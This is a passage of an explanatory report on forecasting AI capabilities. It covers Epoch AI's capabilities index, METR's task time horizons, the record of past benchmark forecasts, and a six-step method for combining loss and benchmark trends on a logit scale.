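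Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between models and changes in the rate of progress are meaningful. Epoch AI scores only models with at least four benchmark results.

### A straight line with a bend

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year. A separate Epoch AI analysis, with data up to December 2025, fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of record-setting models. The slope was 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterward.

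The earlier trend of 8.3 points a year underpredicted later scores. GPT-4 Turbo scored 127 in April 2024, so the trend would have put the record at about 141 by November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. Ho and colleagues instead extended the trend from September 2024, and their forecast was only slightly too low. All the models that set records after that date were reasoning models.

The date and size of the bend are uncertain. When Epoch AI refitted the lines to many random resamples of the data, the bend fell anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024, and the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The comparison favoured two lines over one in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily it penalised the extra line. Ho and colleagues also tested a similar procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time.

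Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and scored each on how well it predicted later data for four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics measure and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, the best forecasts came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not determine a growth rate. On WeirdML, one straight line did best, although there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions that recent RL has targeted. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where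 a program can check the answers and RL is easiest to apply.

The newest results are again above the line. In late October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166, just behind the leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and noted that this was above the trend of reasoning models before Astra. Adding 14 points a year to GPT-5's 150 gives about 168 for that date. The six-point gap equals about five months of progress at that rate, but the published 90% intervals for leading models are often about seven points wide. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched Fable 5.2 on the index, as Zvi noted in *AI #195* on 19 November.

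### Single tests that went from the floor to the ceiling

FrontierMath Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set of 43. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated. The corrections explain little of the rise. Across FrontierMath, 42% of problems were faulty. If the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% overall would have scored only about 9% on the rest.

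Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The best score ARC Prize recorded in March 2026 was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness in September.

These jumps are compatible with steady progress on the index. In an invented example, the index rises by 7 points every six months and two tests both have a difficulty of 158. The problems on the first test are all about equally hard, which gives it a slope of 0.4 per index point, while the second mixes easy and hard problems and has a slope of 0.1.

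| Months | Index | Score, uniform test | Score, mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 6 | 151 | 6% | 33% |
| 12 | 158 | 50% | 50% |
| 18 | 165 | 94% | 67% |
| 24 | 172 | 99.6% | 80% |

A forecaster who knew the uniform test's difficulty and slope could predict its jump from the index. But those constants are estimated from the scores, and at month 6 nearly all the scores are close to zero. Ho and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which would make a forecast too pessimistic.

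The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much a single informative score can improve a forecast. In March there was only one score, near zero, so there was no trend to extend. By July the best score had risen from −5.3 to −0.8 on the logit scale, or about 1.1 a month. Extending that line to early September gives about 66%, close to the actual 62.7%. With only two earlier points, though, the match could easily be luck.

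### Is the steadiness built in?

Ho and colleagues gave the fitting program no release dates or training compute, so the values of C could have followed any pattern over time, not just a straight line. They also tested the index against METR's time horizon, which is not part of its data. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and it explained 85% of the variance among the others. The median was 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same check. Refitting the index on more data changes it little. For example, OpenAI's o1 has a score of 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one.

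Other features of the method do favour a smooth line. Epoch AI draws the trend through record scores, and a record can't fall. Averaging dozens of tests also hides sudden gains on any one of them, as it did in Gadre and colleagues' forecasts of base models' scores. The choice of tests affects the result too. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even with no change in the models.

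The most serious objection is that equal steps on the index may not be equal increases in ability. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where nothing guarantees that going from 115 to 130 is the same gain as going from 85 to 100. The logistic formula sets the distance between models, and a different formula could keep them in the same order but space them differently, which would turn a straight line over time into a curve. The essay adds that companies train for popular tests and researchers write new tests to be just too hard for current models, so part of the trend may come from tests and models being developed in response to each other.

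A single number also cannot describe every model well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted formula explained 71% of the variance on average. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. People fit the scale even less well, because most do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

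The line is therefore straight partly because of the scale, while the order of the models and the finding that progress is rapid depend on the scale much less. This dependence hardly affects forecasts of next year's index value, because the same formula will produce it, but it matters a great deal for predicting what a model with a score of 180 will be able to do.

### How long a task can a model finish?

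METR's time horizon has units that are easier to interpret. METR timed skilled people on mostly software tasks, ranging from very short to many hours long, and then had models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the time people needed, and the horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not report a horizon at 99% reliability because measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the estimate. It also describes the tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work. In METR's earlier studies, models did worse on messier tasks, and worse still when METR judged the whole result and not only whether it passed automatic checks.

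The horizon grows roughly exponentially, so METR summarises the trend as a doubling time, which depends heavily on the starting date. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5.3 hours on the updated task set that METR (2026) introduced in January. The table shows the horizon that each doubling time implies for the best model a year later.

| Period of the fit | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon in November 2026 |
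|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

If progress has sped up, a trend fitted to data from 2019 onward averages the slow early years with the fast recent ones and predicts too little progress. A trend fitted to data from 2024 onward uses fewer models over a shorter period, so one unusually good or bad model can change its slope. The forecasts in the table differ by a factor of five after only a year.

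The growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which implies growth of 10 times a year instead of the 17 times on the newer set. Although the models were unchanged, the update lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

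The index gives a rough cross-check. When Epoch AI launched it, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure since 2023. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the conversion was based on models released in roughly the same years. Ho and colleagues used a similar conversion to forecast a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

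Nobody can yet tell which row of the table was right, because all three forecasts are longer than METR's tasks can measure well. According to a summary by Globaia, the longest measured horizon was roughly 17 hours by April 2026, and METR flags anything above 16 hours as less reliable. To find where the success rate crosses 50%, METR needs long tasks on which the model sometimes fails. It has only five tasks that long, and a success rate estimated from five tasks has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, described in the previous section, cover the whole range of the forecasts.

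In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that the pace of progress inside Anthropic had about doubled, according to Globaia. The benchmark trend came from Anthropic's own version of the index and included unreleased models, so outsiders cannot check it. METR thought the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

### Forecasts that were too low

In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Their forecasts included the MMLU one that Chinchilla beat a year early. On MATH, the set of competition problems, the best model at the time scored about 7%. According to *AI's bewildering rate of change*, the forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but a Google model reached 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected 52% until 2025, and even that had seemed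 surprisingly high to Steinhardt when they made the forecast. In the abstract of his 2022 talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, he called progress on the test "much faster than predicted".

Two of the four benchmark results for 2022 fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been accurate and the results independent, that would happen about 5% of the time. The results were probably not independent, since one good new model can raise several scores at once, so the contest is weaker evidence of overconfidence than of a very large miss on MATH.

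The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, reported in September 2025 that both subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) had also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, a set of questions about long passages. Steinhardt had earlier judged the machine-learning researchers in the institute's 2022 tournament reasonably accurate on MATH and MMLU.

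Some forecasts for 2025 were also too low. The AI Digest asked survey participants to predict the best scores at the end of that year, and Epoch AI published an analysis of the results with the organisers. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, the median forecast was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the forecast was about 20 points too low.

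### Forecasts that were right or too high

In the same survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the published result was 40.7%. However, the published result was too low because Epoch AI had not yet corrected the benchmark's faulty problems.

Steinhardt's forecasts were much better once the 2022 results were in. In July 2022 he published probabilities for the following summer. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. Other forecasters overcorrected. On the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the community's median forecast for 2023 was 76.3%, but the outcome was 69.6%, below the middle half of the forecast distribution.

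| Test and date | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, mid-2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| MATH, mid-2023 | 76.3% | 69.6% | 7 points too high |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |

The most prominent forecast to overestimate the pace of progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group was grading its own work, which makes an unflattering result more credible, but the single figure combines different kinds of quantity. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario.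 The low grade for how much AI had sped up research came mostly from the graders revising their estimate of how large that effect had been at the start.

The largest misses in this record were forecasts that were too low, and the worst came where the starting score was near the floor. But much of the record comes from MATH and MMLU, so it contains fewer independent tests than forecasts. People also tend to mention spectacular misses more often than forecasts that were nearly right.

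Forecasters still disagree widely about how well AI will do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a panel's median forecasts for the best score were low, and the institute noted that recent results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a best score of at least 60% by 2030.

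## How should a forecaster use loss and benchmark trends together?

Two forecasters who predict different scores on the same benchmark may disagree about how fast AI is improving, or they may just have different versions of the test in mind. The six steps below therefore begin by specifying what is being forecast, and they use pretraining loss only where the forecaster has the information needed to make it useful.

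### 1. Fix the target

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as the result of a model, a benchmark, the benchmark's version, the prompts or agent software, the inference budget, the scoring procedure and the date. Changing any of the factors other than the model can also change the score. A forecast should therefore specify all of those other factors and who will measure the score. "The best score on ARC-AGI-3 next year" is too vague, since GPT-6 Astra's best scores on ARC Prize's two harnesses were 62.7% and 99.9%. "The highest score that ARC Prize has verified on the Standard harness, at any reasoning setting, by 31 December 2027" leaves much less room for dispute.

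Even carefully worded forecast questions can have uncertain outcomes. The AI Digest survey for 2025 included RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which a score of 1 matches human experts. The median forecast was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13, but that outcome came from testing Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them. The result for OSWorld, the computer-use test, rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis.

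The forecaster should also work out the highest possible score. On RE-Bench it is about 1.82, the average of the maximum scores on the seven problems, and some participants forecast scores above that.

### 2. Choose a predictor the data can support

| What the forecaster knows | Best predictor | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Data, recipe and planned compute of a training run | Loss curve, then a curve from loss to score | The smaller runs used the same data and recipe |
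| The early part of an RL run | The RL curve | The run is stable and has begun to flatten |
| Only released models and their scores | Trend in scores over time | The test and its conditions stay the same |

Most outsiders are in the situation described in the last row. Costa examined 62 well-known systems to see how often public data would allow a better option. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no estimate of training compute, including every closed release from 2026. None of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR time horizon. Only seven systems had both measurements, which is too few to establish how time horizon varies with compute. Costa picked the systems by hand, so the exact shares mean little. But a larger sample would probably also have few systems with both, because companies stopped publishing training compute and METR mostly tests closed models.

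Release date is a useful predictor because it reflects everything that improves with time, including methods that a compute curve leaves out. Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. On their scale, this would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year with no increase in compute, compared with a total trend of 0.55 units a year. A forecaster who extended last year's compute curve would therefore miss around half of the progress. The estimate is rough, since the yearly reduction ranged from nothing to fiftyfold depending on which Llama models they used.

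Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared such predictors directly in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They tested six methods on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard that also had Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The methods used different combinations of four measurements: training compute, release date, Elo rating, and PC-1, a combined benchmark score like the main capability measure that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used.

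The best method predicted PC-1 from the release date and then the benchmark score from PC-1. Using Elo instead of PC-1 did nearly as well. This seems to conflict with Krajewski and colleagues' finding that predicting scores directly from compute worked better than predicting loss first. Predicting an intermediate measure adds error, so it helps only if the measure also adds enough new information. PC-1 combines results from many tests, and Elo combines many votes, which makes forecasts more stable for a benchmark with few scores. In Krajewski and colleagues' experiments, the smaller runs already had scores on the target benchmark, so predicting loss first mostly added error.

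Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with simple agent software. For early 2026, they predicted SWE-bench Verified scores of 55% for agents with a basic setup and 85% for agents that developers had worked hard to optimize. The best published score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, about four points below the higher forecast. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was 88%. One result cannot validate a method, but the 30-point gap between the two predictions, about as large as a year's progress on many benchmarks, shows how much a forecast depends on the assumed agent setup.

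### 3. Fit on the logit scale and check against later data

If random guessing earns points or faulty problems cap the score, the forecaster should first rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. The forecaster should then convert the scores to logits and fit a straight line against release date. A score of exactly zero has no logit, so statisticians commonly add half a success and half a failure to the count before converting.

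Scores near zero should get little weight in the fit because their logits are noisy. A logit estimated from n problems at a score of p has a standard error of about 1/√(np(1−p)). On a 50-problem test, this is 0.28 at a score of 50% and 1.0 at 2%. If scores rise by 1.6 logits a year, an error of 1.0 equals more than seven months of progress.

Some direct evidence supports using logits. Costa compared six models on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On the logit scale, the slope between the two tests was 0.98, so a gain on one came with an almost equal gain on the other, and the scores differed by a roughly constant amount. In plain percentages, the slope was 1.31. With only six models, though, the 95% interval for the logit slope runs from 0.79 to 1.16, and the probit, a similar S-shaped transformation, fits about as well.

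Equal steps on the logit scale may not be equal gains in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises the same objection to Epoch AI's index. The logit scale is useful for forecasting scores, but it doesn't measure how much ability they represent.

A curve that fits past data well may still predict poorly. Epoch AI compared its eight kinds of curve with a method that any forecaster can copy. It fitted each curve to the first few models, predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated this to the end of the data. It measured the errors over several time spans but chose six months as the main test in advance, so it could not pick whichever span favoured a particular curve. It also dropped individual models to see whether the ranking changed.

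Epoch AI repeated the comparison with the data prepared in four ways, because a developer that releases models more often can seem to be improving faster. One version filled in daily values between releases to remove that effect. Loss curves call for the same caution. Lourie, Hu and Cho advise investigators to plot the data and check the fit in their own setting, since a scaling law that holds in one study may fail in another.

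### One error, two ranges

Suppose the best model scores 30% on a benchmark and scores have been rising by 1.6 logits a year. The logit of 30% is −0.85, so the forecast for next year is 0.75, or 68%. Suppose too that the forecast could be wrong by 1.6 logits in either direction.

| Score today | Forecast in a year | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% | 30% | 91% |
| 80% | 95% | 80% | 99% |

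Both rows have the same trend and error, but the range covers 61 points when the score starts at 30% and 19 when it starts at 80%. Adding 1.6 to a logit multiplies the odds of success by about five. At 30% the odds are 0.43 to 1, and multiplying them by five moves the score through the middle of the scale, where one logit corresponds to up to 25 points. At 80% the odds are already 4 to 1, and the same increase moves the score to about 95%, where one logit corresponds to only about 5 points.

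The model that starts at 80% could end the year failing one problem in five, one in 21 or one in 99. Those outcomes would be very different for someone who has to check its work, so the narrower range is not a more confident forecast.

The survey results for 2025 show the same effect. The starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error in points | Error in logits |
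|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 too low | 1.03 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 too low | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 too high | 0.55 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 too low | 0.03 |

In points, the OSWorld forecast looks almost twice as bad as the SWE-bench forecast. In logits they are equally bad.

A forecaster can use past errors like these to set the width of the next range. If the next error comes from the same process as the four in the table, each of the five is equally likely to be the largest, so the next one has an 80% chance of being no larger than 1.03. An 80% range for the benchmark that starts at 30% would then run from 43% to 86%. Statisticians call ranges built this way conformal. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses them to predict missing scores of existing models, also on the logit scale, and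 its 80% ranges narrowed as it used more known scores on the same benchmark.

Four errors from a single year are a weak basis for a range, because one strong model can affect several benchmarks at once. The 2022 forecast for MATH was off by 1.9 logits, so even the wider range of 1.6 would not have included the outcome.

A ceiling below 100% lowers the forecast. Epoch AI found that 87% of SWE-bench Verified problems had been solved by at least one of the many models it ran. If 87% were the highest possible score, a model at 80% with the same trend would reach about 85% in a year instead of 95%. The survey's median forecast of 88% was slightly above that ceiling.

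### 4. Widen the range for every link

Forecasting a benchmark score from compute requires several intermediate estimates, each with its own error. To combine these errors, the forecaster first converts them all to logits.

In an invented example, an outsider expects a company to train its next model with ten times the compute of the last one, give or take a factor of three. In the worked case from earlier sections, ten times the compute lowers the loss from 2.20 to about 2.05, and the uncertainty about compute could move the result by about 0.055 either way. Suppose each 0.1 drop in the loss raises the score by 0.8 logits.

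| Link | Error in its own unit | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the company will use | Threefold | 0.45 |
| Loss at that compute | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Base model's score at that loss | – | 0.60 |
| Gain from post-training | – | 1.00 |

If the errors are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 1.27 logits. At 1.6 logits a year, that equals nine to ten months of progress, so a forecast of when the model will reach a given score would be uncertain by at least that much, even before adding uncertainty about its release date.

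Because the errors are squared before they are added, the total depends mostly on the largest one. Halving the error in the loss forecast lowers the total only from 1.27 to 1.26, while knowing the gain from post-training exactly would lower it to 0.79. A forecaster with limited time should work on the largest source of error, which for a released model is rarely the loss forecast.

The errors may not be independent. If they all went in the same direction, the total would be 2.29. They can also offset each other. If a company moves compute from pretraining to RL, as Epoch AI believes OpenAI did for GPT-5, the pretraining estimate will be too high and the post-training estimate too low.

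A new version of the benchmark adds another conversion to the forecast. Costa compared the seven systems that METR had measured on both its older and newer task sets. On logarithmic scales, the slope of the newer horizons against the older ones was 1.21, so two models whose horizons differ 16-fold on the older set would differ about 28-fold on the newer one (95% interval: 17-fold to 47-fold). A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting for this would see an acceleration that came partly from the change of tasks.

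Many measurements from one source also provide less evidence than the same number of independent measurements. In Costa's record, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks and methods, so a flaw in either would affect all of them, and a range calculated as if they were independent would be too narrow.

### 5. Give a change of method its own weight

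The range around a trend describes how far results usually differ from it while developers keep improving models in the usual way. It doesn't account for a new method that changes the trend. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-time jump and a steeper trend. Several changes came within the same few months, including more RL, longer reasoning and more inference compute, so forecasters can't use the data to separate their effects.

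It is better to make two forecasts, one with a new method and one without, and weight them. In the example that starts at 30%, suppose a new method arrives halfway through the year, adds 0.8 logits at once and doubles the slope. The total gain is 3.2 logits instead of 1.6, and the score reaches 91% instead of 68%.

Suppose the error of 1.6 marks a 90% range and the errors follow a bell curve. The chance of a score above 91% is then 5% without the new method and 50% with it. If the forecaster gives the new method a one-in-four chance, the overall chance of a score above 91% rises to about 16%. The central forecast moves much less than the chance of an extreme result. The one-in-four figure has to be a judgement, because the public record contains only one well-measured change of this kind.

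A forecaster should also give some weight to possible changes in the trend. Ho and colleagues mention that growth in training compute may slow, which would flatten the trend, and that AI systems helping with AI research may steepen it.

The forecaster can also watch for signs that the trend has already changed. When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace of progress, their method usually detected it within two or three months. On real data, they estimated that the pace rose by a factor of 1.95 in 2024, just under their twofold threshold for an alarm. Since the method is prone to false alarms, an alarm justifies a closer look but not a new forecast. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar check for their capability boundaries. If many more than 2% of new models score above the boundary, developers have probably found a better recipe and the curve needs refitting.

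### 6. Record the forecast and score it

A useful forecast record contains the exact target, the date, the data behind the forecast, the median, the range, the weight on a new method and the reasons. Costa also asks for a frozen backtest, a test on past data whose rules the forecaster fixes before seeing the results.

Forecasters' explanations matter because a wrong forecast alone doesn't show whether the forecaster misjudged the trend or started from an out-of-date score. Epoch AI read the explanations that several dozen survey participants gave for their forecasts. On Cybench, many did not extend the existing trend, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. On SWE-bench Verified, some participants started from 55% even though o3 had reached 71.7%, because the organisers updated the reference figure only several weeks after the survey opened.

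A forecaster can grade a yes-or-no forecast with a penalty equal to the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. In the example that starts at 30%, the chance that the benchmark score passes 50% within a year is about 78%, ignoring any new method. The penalty for that forecast is 0.05 if the score passes 50% and 0.61 if it does not.

The usual way to check forecast ranges is to count how often they contain the outcome. This takes many forecasts, because even if a forecaster's 80% ranges are perfectly calibrated, six or fewer out of ten will contain the outcome about 12% of the time, and more often if the outcomes depend on the same few models.

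### One score, an index or a date

Sometimes the best way to improve a forecast is to change what it predicts. A single benchmark score is the right target when someone will use that benchmark to make a decision and scores are not near the floor or ceiling. An index that combines many benchmarks is better for questions about general progress over several years, since it outlasts any one test. Epoch AI now builds its index from 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. It includes the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks, so a correction need not appear as a jump in ability.

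A forecaster can also turn an index forecast into a forecast for a single test, using the test's difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues suggest this mainly for tests that few models have taken. They warn that it can fail on tests that measure something unusual, such as the image-based GeoBench, and that extrapolating from the test's own scores may work better in those cases.

A forecast date is useful for decisions that depend on a threshold, such as having security measures ready before a model can do a certain kind of work. But errors in the date are lopsided. In the example that starts at 30%, a trend of 1.6 logits a year reaches 80% in about 17 months. At twice that rate it takes about eight months, and at a rate of zero it never gets there. Equal errors in either direction on the logit scale can therefore produce a range of dates with no upper limit, so it is clearer to give the chance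 of crossing the threshold by each of several dates.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, estimates when METR's time horizon will reach a skilled person's workday, workweek, workmonth and workyear. It fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon, repeats the fit on 10,000 random resamples of the models and reports the middle 90% of the dates. The paper notes that these ranges leave out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks. The fitting period also affects the dates. The dates below use METR's three doubling times and again start from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025.

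| Doubling time | Workweek (40 hours) | Workyear (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | August 2027 | November 2030 |
| 131 days | December 2026 | December 2028 |
| 89 days | August 2026 | December 2027 |

The dates for a workweek horizon are a year apart, and those for a workyear horizon are almost three years apart. The statistical model used to estimate the horizons also matters. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) fits other statistical models to METR's public data and proposes new horizon estimates.

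The earliest date forecast for AI to complete workweek-long tasks has already passed, but METR's tasks are too short to show whether that forecast was right. A threshold that no test can measure is a poor forecasting target, even if it is important.

### Are these forecasts too fragile for decisions?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data, which most people fit with an exponential, and finds that the fastest growth is already over. It aims mainly to show that the data can't rule out a slowdown, not to predict one.

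Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replies that the next model released after the analysis broke away from the predicted curve. It argues that every real-world exponential trend eventually flattens, but seldom at the moment someone happens to be analysing it. That is a fair objection to using the curve as a forecast, but it does not restore confidence in the exponential, since one new model cannot show where a trend will be in three years. The two curves are nearly identical before growth starts to slow, so the data will clearly favour one of them only after the slowdown has begun or failed to appear.

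Agreement between several trends might help a forecaster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that independent trends in compute, benchmarks and task length can support one another, although extrapolation always assumes no abrupt changes. But the trends may not be independent. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that the apparent speed-up in both Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons may come from a flaw that both measurements share.

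The fair comparison for forecasts about a year ahead is with assuming that scores will not change. In the 2025 survey, that assumption would have given a root-mean-square error of 1.57 logits across the four benchmarks, compared with 0.65 for the median forecasts. This is a large improvement, although the participants had the advantage of knowing about o3, and four benchmarks in one year are a small sample.

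How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on the decision. In the example, the chance that the score passes 80% within a year is about 26%. A company that needs a year to strengthen its security before then should start now, and no plausible correction to the trend would change this. A plan that only works if the score passes 80% in a particular quarter of 2029 needs more accuracy than any of these methods has shown.

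### Is loss beside the point?

The other objection is that users care about working code and correct answers, not loss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the relation between loss and general intelligence is unclear. The chain of errors above seems to support this objection, since a better loss forecast barely improved the score forecast.

A developer choosing between two designs can rely mostly on loss if both will get the same training text, post-training and tests, because most of the uncertainty about the later stages affects both designs equally. The developer can measure the difference in loss with small runs, long before there is a finished model to test. A developer can also compare a large run's loss with the forecast within days of starting it. If the loss is well above the forecast, something is probably wrong with the run, and the developer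 can find out before using most of the compute.

The advantage is lost when the designs use different data, because lower loss may then go with worse results after fine-tuning, as the earlier comparison of fifty same-size models suggests. People outside the company never see the loss, so they have to rely on published scores.
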